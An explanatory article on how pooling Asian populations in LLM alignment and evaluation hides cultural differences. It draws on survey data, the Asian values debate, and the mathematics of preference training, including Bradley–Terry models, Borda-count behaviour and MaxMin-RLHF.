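# Pan-Asian alignment of large language models and the differences it hides within Asia

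## What pan-Asian alignment means

Alignment means training and steering a large language model so that its behaviour fits what people want or value. Cultural alignment is how well that behaviour fits a particular population, such as adults in Thailand. Pan-Asian alignment is any alignment or scoring that treats Asia, or a large part of it, as one population. The phrase is a description, not a technical term. It covers both deliberate choices, such as a prompt that tells a model to answer as an East Asian would, and routine reporting, such as a table that averages over ten Asian countries.

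Suppose managers in Tokyo, Delhi and Jakarta each ask an assistant how to choose between two equally qualified applicants, and it tells all of them to consider each applicant's university, family background and how well the person will fit in. In Japan, the advice about universities supports an elitism under which only graduates of prestigious ones get good jobs. In India, family background can be a proxy for caste. In Indonesia, "fitting in" may count against someone from the east of the country, which other Indonesians tend to see as less developed. The example is invented, but experts from these countries described the prejudices for the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The report covers an exercise in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had people from nine countries look for cultural bias in language models.

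Before the exercise, the experts voted on the kinds of bias that worried them most in their own countries. The Japanese experts chose gender, socio-economic status and race or ethnicity. The Indian experts chose caste, religion and gender, and the Indonesian experts chose socio-economic status, geography and religion. Any two of these lists share exactly one concern, and no concern appears on all three. A developer who merged the lists and kept the most frequent concerns would get gender, religion and socio-economic status. That combination matches none of the three lists and omits caste, the Indian experts' first choice. IMDA guarded against this by adding a category for problems peculiar to one country, and remarked that most studies "may treat Asia as a bloc". The 54 experts came from nine countries, about six per country, so their lists are informed opinion and no substitute for a survey,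 but they are enough to illustrate the effect of merging.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and the merging can happen at more than one. The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The mix of text matters a good deal. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, put Southeast Asian languages at less than 0.5 percent of the training data of Llama 2, an earlier model from Meta. After pretraining, a model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions.

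Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In preference training, the next step, people only have to compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The difference between two scores represents the odds that a person would choose one answer over the other, and equal scores mean even odds. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point.

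Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model. This has a limited effect on pooling because, with either method, the usual training record includes which answer was preferred but not who chose it.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) recounts that OpenAI took prompts customers had sent to an earlier GPT-3 model and hired 40 labellers through Upwork and ScaleAI. OpenAI's own paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the labellers rated each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality and then ranked all the outputs for a prompt.

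### How researchers measure cultural fit

Researchers usually test alignment by giving the model a survey question that people in some country have already answered. They either ask it many times and count the answers, or ask it once and record the probability the model gives to each option. The people surveyed and the model then each have an answer distribution, which is the share of responses or probability for each option.

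If 40 percent of a country's respondents strongly agree with a statement, 30 percent agree, 20 percent disagree and 10 percent strongly disagree, a model that always replies "strongly agree" matches the most common answer but not the answers of the other 60 percent. Comparing full distributions of answers reveals this mismatch, which comparing only the most common answers would miss. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares models' distributions with those from surveys, mainly about religion, by the US-based Pew Research Center in India, Sri Lanka, East Asia and Southeast Asia. Many other studies take their human answers from the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in dozens of countries.

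Survey replies show little of what an assistant does in a long conversation, and a model could match a country's distribution of answers while giving that country's users poor advice. Researchers must also use their own judgment to choose whose answers to compare with the model's. The same model gets a different score when compared with answers from Japan than with answers from East Asia as a whole.

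### Where pooling enters

Pooling means combining data or scores from several groups without keeping track of which group each came from. It can happen when people are chosen to give feedback, when a developer combines their choices, when a prompt uses one label for several groups, and when scores are averaged at the end.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) said that a model's labellers should include members of the groups it will affect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a discussion of whose culture such training reflects, reports that the labellers for InstructGPT, released in 2022, were 22 percent Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American by nationality. A developer could truthfully report that over two fifths of them were Asian, but this would tell a user in Osaka or Surabaya very little, because the 44 percent covers only two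 nationalities. The group was also small. Nineteen labellers answered the satisfaction survey that OpenAI sent out with its demographic one, and 22 percent of a group that size is about four people. The labellers followed OpenAI's detailed written instructions on what counted as helpful, truthful and harmless, and used their own judgement where the instructions left room for it. OpenAI has since opened feedback to ChatGPT's users, in 193 countries as of January 2024, but must still decide how to use this wider range of feedback.

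*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists how to combine differing preferences among its open questions. Imagine that 100 labellers compare two replies to a delicate family question. Sixty prefer the blunt reply, and the 40 who prefer the tactful one all come from one country. An ordinary reward model, which receives only the replies, learns to score bluntness somewhat higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards bluntness for everyone, including users in the country where every labeller chose tact. Recruiting a more varied team does not solve this problem by itself.

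A label in a prompt can pool Asian cultures after a model has been trained. Cultural prompting uses a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user does not normally see, to change the culture that a model expresses. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) treats it as a simple alternative to pretraining a model for a specific culture or changing the language of the prompt. The label may name a country, or it may say "Asian" or "East Asian", in which case the model has to produce some composite. Probably the most common reason for thinking this harmless appears in the same paper, which says that differences within regions are noticeable but the most notable ones lie between Eastern and Western societies. Even if that is true, it does not justify a regional label, because people within each region can also differ widely from one another.

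The averaged score is the easiest of these to overlook because it affects only what people believe about the model. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tests a method for bringing models closer to the preferences of 20 countries, half of them Asian. For one of the models, the method cut the average distance between model and country by 23.7 percent. With the same model, the distance for Iran grew by 33.5 percent, and it also grew with two of the other models. These increases are visible only because the paper reports each country separately. The paper's regional groups can also mislead. Bangladesh is the only country in its South Asia group, so a "South Asian" result would include no one from India or Pakistan.

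Results can be reported separately for each Asian country. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of what models know about Asian cultures, compares scores by country. It uses each model's best result across the languages available for that country, so that weak language skills are not mistaken for ignorance of the culture. Scores can vary with the language used. On Korean culture, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent in Korean and 68.8 percent in English.

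### Asia as a single cultural unit

People treated Asia as one culture long before these techniques existed, and in the 1990s the idea had capable defenders in debates about human rights and government. The central question was whether Asia has a single set of values, and anyone who uses a pooled score or a regional prompt assumes that it does.

Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore until 1990, made the most developed case. In *Culture Is Destiny*, Zakaria's 1994 interview with him in *Foreign Affairs*, Lee said that Eastern societies see the individual as part of a family, and the family as part of a wider circle of kin, friends and society. He concluded that government should not try to provide what families provide better. He expected this outlook to last because, over thousands of years, the extended family and the clan had carried people through the rise and collapse of Chinese dynasties.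 If that is right, institutions designed for people with a different history may fail when transplanted, however well they work at home. In the conversations that Gardels collects in *The Sage of Singapore*, Lee said that societies would adopt the Western values that helped them perform and survive, and reject those that did not.

People less often remember how narrowly Lee defined the group. When Zakaria asked him about an Asian model, he replied, "I don't think there is an Asian model as such." By East Asians he meant the people of Korea, Japan, China and Vietnam, though he added that Indian culture stressed similar values. He described to Gardels an East Asian sphere, an Indian-Hindu sphere that included much of Southeast Asia, and an overlay of Muslim culture "completely different" from the Hindu. Someone who writes "answer as an Asian would" in a prompt is therefore assuming a single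 Asian culture, which even the best-known champion of Asian values did not believe in.

Mahathir Mohamad, then prime minister of Malaysia, made a claim about more of Asia and relied on a survey. In a Washington speech that Snow reports in *Engage Don't Contain*, he cited a 1994 United States Information Agency study in which East Asians ranked an orderly society and harmony as their top social values, while Americans ranked freedom of expression and personal freedom highest. Nearly 70 percent of the East Asians stressed respect for learning, against 15 percent of the Americans. These large gaps are the best evidence his side produced. But the study's "East Asians" combined Japanese, Thais, Chinese, Koreans, Malaysians, Singaporeans, Indonesians and Filipinos into the kind of pooled score at issue here. The respondents were officials, business people, scholars and professionals, as Milner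 notes in *What's Happened to Asian Values?*, and the same survey found differences within the region. Mahathir himself conceded that values vary as much between town and country as between nations.

Ministers and representatives of Asian states adopted the Bangkok Declaration, or *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), ahead of that year's World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. This official text is more careful than its reputation suggests. It affirms that human rights are universal, and asks that people consider them with regard to "national and regional particularities" and to differing historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. It does not list values that all Asians share. The strongest idea behind it is that people can call a standard universal when it is really the standard of whoever wrote it. Singapore's foreign minister made this point well at Vienna,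 warning against a universalism that serves to "deny or mask the reality of diversity". The warning applies equally to a regional standard that masks diversity within Asia.

Many Asians rejected the governments' account of them. Green Left's *Human rights* reported that Asian non-government organisations issued a statement before the Declaration came out, insisting that human rights were of universal concern. Kim Dae Jung, a veteran of the South Korean opposition who later became the country's president, replied directly to Lee in *Is Culture Destiny?*, subtitled "The Myth of Asia's Anti-Democratic Values". Kim came from one of the four nations that Lee had named as East Asian. The *Our Common Humanity Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998) called theories of Asian values "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism.

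The economist Amartya Sen gave the fullest answer in a 1997 lecture in New York, *Human Rights and Asian Values*. He argued that about 60 percent of humanity lived in Asia, and that no values both applied to all of these people and set them apart from everyone else. He thought that seeing them as one group reflected a European perspective. Narrowing the claim to East Asia did not help much, because Japan, China and Korea differ from one another and each is diverse internally. As an example, he cited an almanac that counted 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among 124 million Japanese. The two groups add up to more than the population because many people belong to both, which a form that allows one religion per person could not record.

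Sen then conceded that diversity does not rule out common traits. Asian societies could differ widely and still all support elderly parents better than Western ones do, since "diversities need not apply to every field". He therefore had to argue separately that a distrust of liberty was not one of the shared traits. He pointed to the Indian emperor Ashoka, who had edicts on tolerance carved in stone in the third century BC, and to Confucius, who advised a man serving a prince to tell him the truth even if it gave offence. Confucius also approved of a son who covered up his father's theft of a sheep. In that case, loyalty to family conflicts with obedience to the state, two values grouped together in the authoritarian reading of Asia.

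This seems decisive against the claim that Asia has one value system. It is less effective against Lee's narrower claim about the family in a few countries, and texts by sages and emperors cannot show what people in those countries think today. Sen's concession in effect turns the dispute into factual questions about particular values and groups. Milner, a historian writing after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 had made Asian values unfashionable, reached much the same conclusion. He found little evidence of a coherent value system across Asia, but thought it just as wrong to conclude that culture had stopped mattering. According to a study he cites, Malay business people found the Chinese habit of charging relatives interest repugnant to their sense of family obligation. Both groups might well agree in a survey that family is important, but they would disagree about whether to charge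 a relative interest.

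## What surveys show about differences among people in Asia

Survey researchers have since answered many of the factual questions that Sen and Milner left open.

### The surveys and their gaps

The World Values Survey covers the most countries. University scholars around the world have run it since 1981, according to a Pew Research Center study of religion in China (2023). Its national samples are modest. The International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry, *World Values Survey* (2024), lists 1,023 respondents for Macau. With a sample of that size, chance alone can shift a national percentage by about three points in either direction, and most minorities have too few respondents to analyse separately.

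Pew's surveys cover fewer places in more depth. *Religion in India* (Sahgal, Evans and colleagues, 2021) draws on face-to-face interviews with 29,999 adults in 17 languages. Pew interviewed extra Muslims, Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists, Jains and residents of the Northeast so that it could report on these groups, then weighted the answers to match the census. *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* (Evans, Cooperman and colleagues, 2024) covers 10,390 adults in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. *Buddhism, Islam and Religious Pluralism in South and Southeast Asia* (Pew Research Center, 2023) covers 13,122 adults in Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand. *Mind the Gap* scores language models against these surveys.

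The largest gap in coverage is mainland China, where the government does not let foreign organisations conduct surveys. Pew also left out North Korea, Mongolia, Laos, Myanmar and Bhutan for political or practical reasons, and its interviewers in India could not work in the Kashmir Valley, Manipur or Sikkim. People may also have been franker in some places than in others. Interviewers telephoned people in Japan but met them in person in Vietnam. Scholars have observed that Singaporeans often keep quiet about views they think their government dislikes, and Pew warns that this could affect answers about other religious communities.

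### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The best-known summary of the World Values Survey is a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. They took each country's average answers to ten questions and looked for the two combinations of answers that accounted for most of the differences between countries. The map plots each country as a point, with these two combinations as its axes.

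The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country sits near the traditional end if its people consider God very important, want children to learn obedience, take strong pride in the nation, respect authority and disapprove of abortion. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while people at the self-expression end are more trusting, more accepting of homosexuality and more willing to sign a petition. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent studies have found similar dimensions, so the axes are probably not an artifact of one dataset.

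Inglehart and Welzel also grouped the countries on their map into zones, and Asian countries fall into several of them. In recent versions of the map, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan belong to a strongly secular Confucian zone. India and Thailand belong to a West and South Asian zone, and Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh to an African-Islamic zone near the traditional and survival ends of the axes. The mostly Catholic Philippines has appeared among the Latin American countries. For their tests, Abels and colleagues chose nine places on the outer edge of the map, including three in Asia (Japan, Taiwan and Jordan). An average for the continent would fall in the interior, away from all three.

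The zones are a better guide than "Asia", but each still combines countries whose people can disagree sharply about a particular question, as people in Japan and South Korea do about same-sex marriage. The zones' borders also depend partly on religion and history, not just on the survey answers.

### Religion, marriage and law

The importance of religion divides Asia more than any other question here. Religion Unplugged's *Examining The Countries That Are The Most (And Least) Religious* (2023) scores the 64 countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2017–2022) by subtracting the share of people who call religion "not at all" important from the share who call it "very important". Indonesia has the highest score, at 98, followed in Asia by countries such as Bangladesh at 94, while Singapore scores 24, China −40 and Japan −42. Only Czechia, at −44, scores lower than Japan, so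 Asian countries span almost the whole range of scores.

The table shows Pew's figures for religion alongside its figures for same-sex marriage, which come from Pew Research Center's *Across Asia, views of same-sex marriage vary widely* (2023). India's figure for religion comes from The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Exploring Religion and Identity Politics in India*, and mainland China's comes from the World Values Survey. Populations are rounded.

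| Place | Religion "very important" (%) | Favour legal same-sex marriage (%) | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 3 | no figure | 1,400 |
| Japan | 6 | 68 | 125 |
| Hong Kong | 11 | 58 | 7 |
| Taiwan | 11 | 45 | 23 |
| South Korea | 16 | 41 | 52 |
| Vietnam | 26 | 65 | 100 |
| Singapore | 36 | 45 | 6 |
| Thailand | 65 | 60 | 70 |
| Cambodia | 67 | 57 | 17 |
| India | 84 | 53 | 1,400 |
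| Malaysia | 85 | 18 | 34 |
| Sri Lanka | 92 | 23 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 98 | 5 | 280 |

The share of South Koreans who call religion very important varies slightly by survey. It is 10 percent in the World Values Survey, 16 percent in Pew's survey, and 18 percent in a later Pew Research Center survey, reported in *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World*. These differences are small compared with the gap of around 80 points between South Korea and Indonesia.

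The word "religion" raises a more serious doubt. The Chinese term in the World Values Survey, *zongjiao*, suggests organised religion with clergy and official oversight, as do the usual Japanese and Korean terms. Many Chinese people regard offerings to ancestors as custom rather than religion. According to Pew Research Center's *Is China a religious country or not?*, three quarters of Chinese adults had visited a family grave in the past year, though only 3 percent call religion very important. In Japan 70 percent, and in Vietnam 86 percent, had offered food, water or drinks to their ancestors in the past year. Even estimates of the number of believers vary by source. Evans and colleagues found that 38 percent of Vietnamese adults identify as Buddhist, while the country's census put the figure at 5 percent of the population, apparently because it counted only people who had registered with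 the official Buddhist organisation.

Changing the question can also reverse the order of countries. Far fewer Singaporeans than Thais call religion very important, but slightly more believe in God or unseen beings (87 percent against 81). So the figures in the table do not show which Asians are more religious in every sense. This does not justify pooling, because if one question measures different things in Tokyo and Jakarta, an average of the two sets of answers is harder to interpret than either set alone.

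Opinion on same-sex marriage follows a different pattern. Thais and Cambodians are much more religious than South Koreans by the measure in the table, but they are also more likely to favour same-sex marriage. The percentage in favour also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Pew Research Center's *Topline Questionnaire* (2023) gives the full distribution of answers. In Japan, 11 percent strongly favour same-sex marriage and 8 percent strongly oppose it, so most people hold a mild view. In India, where a smaller share of people favour it overall, 28 percent strongly favour it and 31 percent strongly oppose it.

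Pew asked Buddhists whether their country should base its laws on Buddhist dharma, a broad term for the Buddha's teachings and the practices that stem from them. In Cambodia 96 percent said yes, compared with 80 percent in Sri Lanka and 56 percent in Thailand. Pew also asked Muslims about making sharia the law of the land, which 86 percent favoured in Malaysia and 64 percent in Indonesia. A Cambodian Buddhist and a Malaysian Muslim who both said yes want different and largely incompatible laws. A pooled result showing that most believers in the region want religious law would be true in a way, but it would hide this difference.

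### Two ways to average Asia

An average for Asia requires a choice about how much weight to give each place. When the thirteen places in the table count equally, an average of 46 percent of people call religion very important. Weighted by population, the average is 47 percent.

The two results agree only by coincidence. India and China make up 79 percent of the combined population, and their answers lie near opposite ends of the scale, so in the weighted average they largely cancel out. The effect is plain when one of them is missing:

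| Places included | Each place counts equally (%) | Weighted by population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All thirteen | 46 | 47 |
| Without mainland China | 50 | 75 |
| Without India | 43 | 22 |

The weighted figure can therefore make Asia look very religious or hardly religious at all, depending on whether a survey organisation could run its survey in China, which Pew could not. *Pew Revises Method for Measuring Religion in China* (Liu, 2025) reports that 1.3 billion people are about 90 percent of China's population, which implies a total of about 1.4 billion. China's weight follows from that total, and no plausible correction to it would change the pattern.

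Equal weights avoid this instability but count Singapore's 6 million people as much as India's 1.4 billion. The result also depends on which smaller countries are included. Adding Bangladesh, where 97 percent call religion very important, and the Philippines, where the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports 92 percent, raises the equally weighted average from 46 to 53 percent. Pew usually reports the median, the middle value when places are ranked, which also gives Cambodia the same weight as India. Median support for same-sex marriage is 49 percent.

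A population-weighted average estimates what a randomly chosen person in the included countries would say, while an average that counts each country equally describes a typical country. Here, neither average matches any actual public, because no place in the table lies between Singapore's 36 percent and Thailand's 65 percent.

### Variation within countries

The argument against an Asian average also applies to national averages. Taras, Steel and Kirkman, in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), combined 558 studies that measured cultural values using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework. They found that about 80 percent of the variation in these values was within countries rather than between them. They concluded that country is often a poor proxy for culture, and that occupation or social class may sometimes be a better one.

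Two countries can differ greatly even when 80 percent of the variation in answers lies within countries. Suppose that 20 percent of people in one country say yes to a question and 60 percent do so in another country of the same size. For a yes-or-no question, statisticians measure variation as the share saying yes multiplied by the share saying no. Across both countries together, 40 percent say yes, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Within the countries, the variation is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, an average of 0.20. The remaining 0.04, or 17 percent of the total, is the variation between the countries. Yet a gap of 40 points is very large by the standards of opinion research, too large to treat the two publics as one.

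In *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* (2020), Muthukrishna and colleagues used a measure of this kind, the fixation index from population genetics, to calculate the cultural distance between countries from answers to many World Values Survey questions. The index is zero when two populations have identical answer distributions. They published scales of distance from the United States and from China. They also compared regions within countries and found the United States relatively uniform, so other large countries may vary more internally.

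The same calculation works for the first table. Across the twelve places with figures for both questions, each counted equally, differences between places account for about 15 percent of the variation in support for same-sex marriage and about 46 percent of the variation in whether people call religion very important. Knowing where people live therefore helps a good deal in predicting their answer about religion, but less in predicting their answer about same-sex marriage.

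Some differences within a country are as large as those between countries. In Taiwan, 75 percent of adults under 35 favour same-sex marriage, compared with 33 percent of older adults. Support in the younger group is higher than the overall support in any place in the table, while support in the older group is lower than in South Korea as a whole. In South Korea, support is 15 points higher among women than among men. Among Hindus in India, 87 percent in the Central region say that speaking Hindi is very important to being truly Indian, compared with 27 percent in the South. This 60-point gap is almost as wide as the gap between Japan and Indonesia over same-sex marriage.

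One needs to know both a person's religion and their country to predict whether they think it is acceptable to leave their religion for another. In Singapore, 84 percent of Muslims say it is unacceptable, but only 36 percent of Buddhists do. In Cambodia, 82 percent of Buddhists say it is unacceptable.

Country averages still seem to provide plenty of information. A country often has its own school system, laws and national press, and the resulting differences between countries can be large even when most variation lies within them. Small differences on many questions also add up, so a full set of answers can distinguish two publics that look alike on any one question. Replacing an Asian average with national ones removes a large error on a question such as the importance of religion, and a smaller one on questions that divide people within each country.

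### Where Asian publics agree

On some questions, a pooled answer for Asia would mislead few people. Belief in karma, the idea that good and bad deeds bring their own consequences, is common in all six countries of Pew's 2022 survey, from 70-odd percent in Singapore and Malaysia to 97 percent in Cambodia. In India, 77 percent of both Hindus and Muslims believe in it, although karma has no traditional place in Islam. In the six countries of the 2022 survey, most people in every major religious group would also accept members of other religions as neighbours. In India, however, 45 percent of Hindus would refuse a neighbour from at least one other religious group.

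Lee Kuan Yew's argument has the most support on family duty. The vast majority of Indians in every major religious group say that respecting elders is very important to their faith. In all five places that Evans and colleagues surveyed, most Buddhists say that a person who does not respect elders cannot be truly Buddhist, though the share ranges from 55 percent in Japan to 88 percent in Vietnam. Care for the dead is similarly widespread. Besides the offerings in Japan and Vietnam and the grave visits in China, about nine in ten people in Sri Lanka and Thailand say that someone in their household performs rituals on the anniversary of a relative's death. In Sri Lanka, roughly eight in ten or more people in each religious group say this, whether they are Buddhist, Muslim, Christian or Hindu.

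These shared answers fit Sen's concession that a diverse continent can have traits in common. They do not show that these traits are unique to Asia, because people elsewhere also respect their elders and tend graves. The answers are also fairly general. For example, most Sri Lankan Buddhists and most Indian Hindus agree that belonging to their country's majority religion matters to being truly part of the nation, but that religion is Buddhism in Sri Lanka and Hinduism in India.

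## What averaging over groups loses

Differences between Asian publics limit how well any single set of answers can fit them all. Anyone who knows each public's answer distribution can calculate this limit exactly, without looking at a model.

### Divergence and the pooling identity

The calculation needs a divergence, a number for how far apart two answer distributions are. A standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(i) be the share of people who choose option i on a survey question, and Q(i) the probability that a model gives to the same option. Then

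KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)],

where Σ adds up the terms for all the options and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q usually changes it, and it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an option that some people choose.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has neither problem, because swapping P and Q does not change it and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. As *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) explains, it is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their equal mixture. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives the version for any number of groups with any weights.

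Suppose that group k makes up a share wₖ of a population and has the answer distribution Pₖ. The pooled distribution P̄ is the weighted average of all the Pₖ. A model that does not know who is asking has to give everyone the same distribution Q, and its average divergence from the groups is Σ wₖ KL(Pₖ‖Q). Each logarithm in this sum splits into two parts, because ln(Pₖ/Q) = ln(Pₖ/P̄) + ln(P̄/Q). The second part is the same for every group, so averaging it over the groups gives KL(P̄‖Q). Therefore

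Σ wₖ KL(Pₖ‖Q) = KL(P̄‖Q) + Σ wₖ KL(Pₖ‖P̄).

The first term on the right is the model's misfit to the pool, and better training can reduce it to zero. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the groups. It does not contain Q, so no single Q can remove it. Squared error splits in the same way, and the equivalent loss in the previous section's two-country example is the 0.04 of variation between the countries.

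To see the size of the effect, take three equal groups that answer yes to a question at rates of 90, 50 and 10 percent. The pooled rate is 50 percent, and a model that answers yes half the time matches it exactly. Yet the model's divergence from the first group is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats. It is the same for the third group and zero for the second, which makes an average of 0.245. Other models do worse:

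| Model answers yes (%) | Divergence from the pool | Mean divergence from the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.245 |
| 70 | 0.087 | 0.333 |
| 90 | 0.511 | 0.756 |

Apart from rounding, the last column is always 0.245 higher than the middle one. If 50 percent of each of the three groups had answered yes, the middle column would be unchanged and the last column would equal it. A developer who sees only the divergence from the pool cannot tell which case applies.

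Real Asian data can produce a loss of this size. Across the twelve places with figures on both questions in the previous section, weighted equally, the loss is 0.27 nats for whether religion is very important and 0.08 nats for same-sex marriage. With a loss of 0.27 nats, a model with the right figures for each place would give people's actual answers about 31 percent more probability (as a geometric average) than the best single model.

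### The same loss in preference training

Pooling raters' choices between answers has the same effect. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first.

If 60 percent of raters choose answer A over answer B 70 percent of the time, and the other 40 percent choose A 20 percent of the time, the pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The reward model therefore learns a gap of zero between the answers. A reward model trained only on the first group would learn a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85, and one trained only on the second would learn a gap of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. With a gap of zero, further training leaves the balance between A and B as it was in the starting model, which may suit neither group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that this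 is an instance of the pooling identity. Minimising the usual training loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the pooled choice rates, so training can reduce only the identity's first term.

The gap would also have been zero if every rater had been indifferent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish universal indifference from an even split between strong, opposing preferences. A second comparison by the same person can reveal the difference. If indifferent raters judged the pair twice, independently, 25 percent would choose A both times, compared with 31 percent in the example above (0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.2²).

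*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) uses paired judgments in this way to estimate how much raters disagree. The developer needs to know that the same person made both judgments, but doesn't need to know who that person is or where they live. The time a rater takes to choose is also a clue to how strong their preference is, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses it to recover the average preference of anonymous raters under a linear model.

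### Preference learning as a Borda count

With three or more answers, pooled training works like an election under the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for cases where the training record omits something that affects raters' choices, such as their nationality. The learned reward then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives.

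Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the scores rank answers in the order of their actual average win rates. Training adjusts an answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give each answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. The third matters a good deal because a real reward model has to generalise from one answer to another. If its scores must be a linear function of fixed features, it can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. DPO also follows the Borda count, as Shirali and colleagues proved that the higher an answer's count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

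*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on these choices would favour red, although most of the group like blue best. This outcome can be defended, because nobody ranks red last, and a developer who has to give users in Osaka and Surabaya the same reply may well want one that everybody finds acceptable.

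The Borda count tends to underweight strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for American college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on the applicants' feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the low-income minority lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college. The researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

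A compromise answer can win even when its average reward is lower. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But a medium summary wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with either alternative, so DPO favours it.

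The choice of alternatives affects the ranking too. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. To see how common such reversals might be, they estimated groups' preferences from 1,519 Pew survey questions and treated the response options as competing answers. For 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking. A developer who adds more blunt replies to a training set could therefore change the order of the tactful ones even if raters' preferences stay the same.

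Many developers collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to a different voting rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Blue would then beat red in the colour example, since it wins both of its contests by three votes to two. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that training also respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Majority voting removes the minority's choices before training starts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that in Malaysia, picking a single winner often discards other answers that most people accept.

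### One reward for several groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem showing that the alignment gap has a minimum size that no amount of data can remove. This gap is how much worse the pooled model does than a model trained for one group alone, judged by that group's own reward.

When raters come from two groups and one group supplies a share η of them, the pooled choice rate lies a fraction 1 − η of the way from that group's rate to the other's. In the example with answers A and B, the groups' rates were 70 and 20 percent, so the pooled rate of 50 percent is 20 points from the majority's rate and 30 points from the minority's. The theorem extends this distance to the learned reward and then to the trained model. The minimum gap is larger for groups that are small or have unusual preferences.

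The theorem's assumptions are choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, a reward that is linear in a fixed set of features, and a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With more than two groups, the theorem applies only to a group that is further from some comparison group than all the others are. The printed bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε is this extra distance, but the proof seems to support only the square of that product. Both versions are above zero, so the qualitative conclusion still holds.

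"Impossibility" is a strong word for what they proved, which is that one reward cannot equal every group's own reward. One model may still serve all the groups well. In the paper's first experiment, 80 percent of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 percent wanted them to be short. Ordinary training of GPT-2, a small early language model, produced reviews that were positive but long. But the two wishes were compatible, and max-min training, which tries to raise the reward of the worst-off group, produced reviews that were both positive and short.

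A second experiment varied the relative size of two groups of users, whom GPT-4 simulated. The table gives the percentage of each group's choices that a single reward model predicted correctly:

| Majority to minority | Majority (%) | Minority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67 | 70 |
| 2:1 | 73 | 49 |
| 6:1 | 72 | 45 |
| 10:1 | 72 | 42 |

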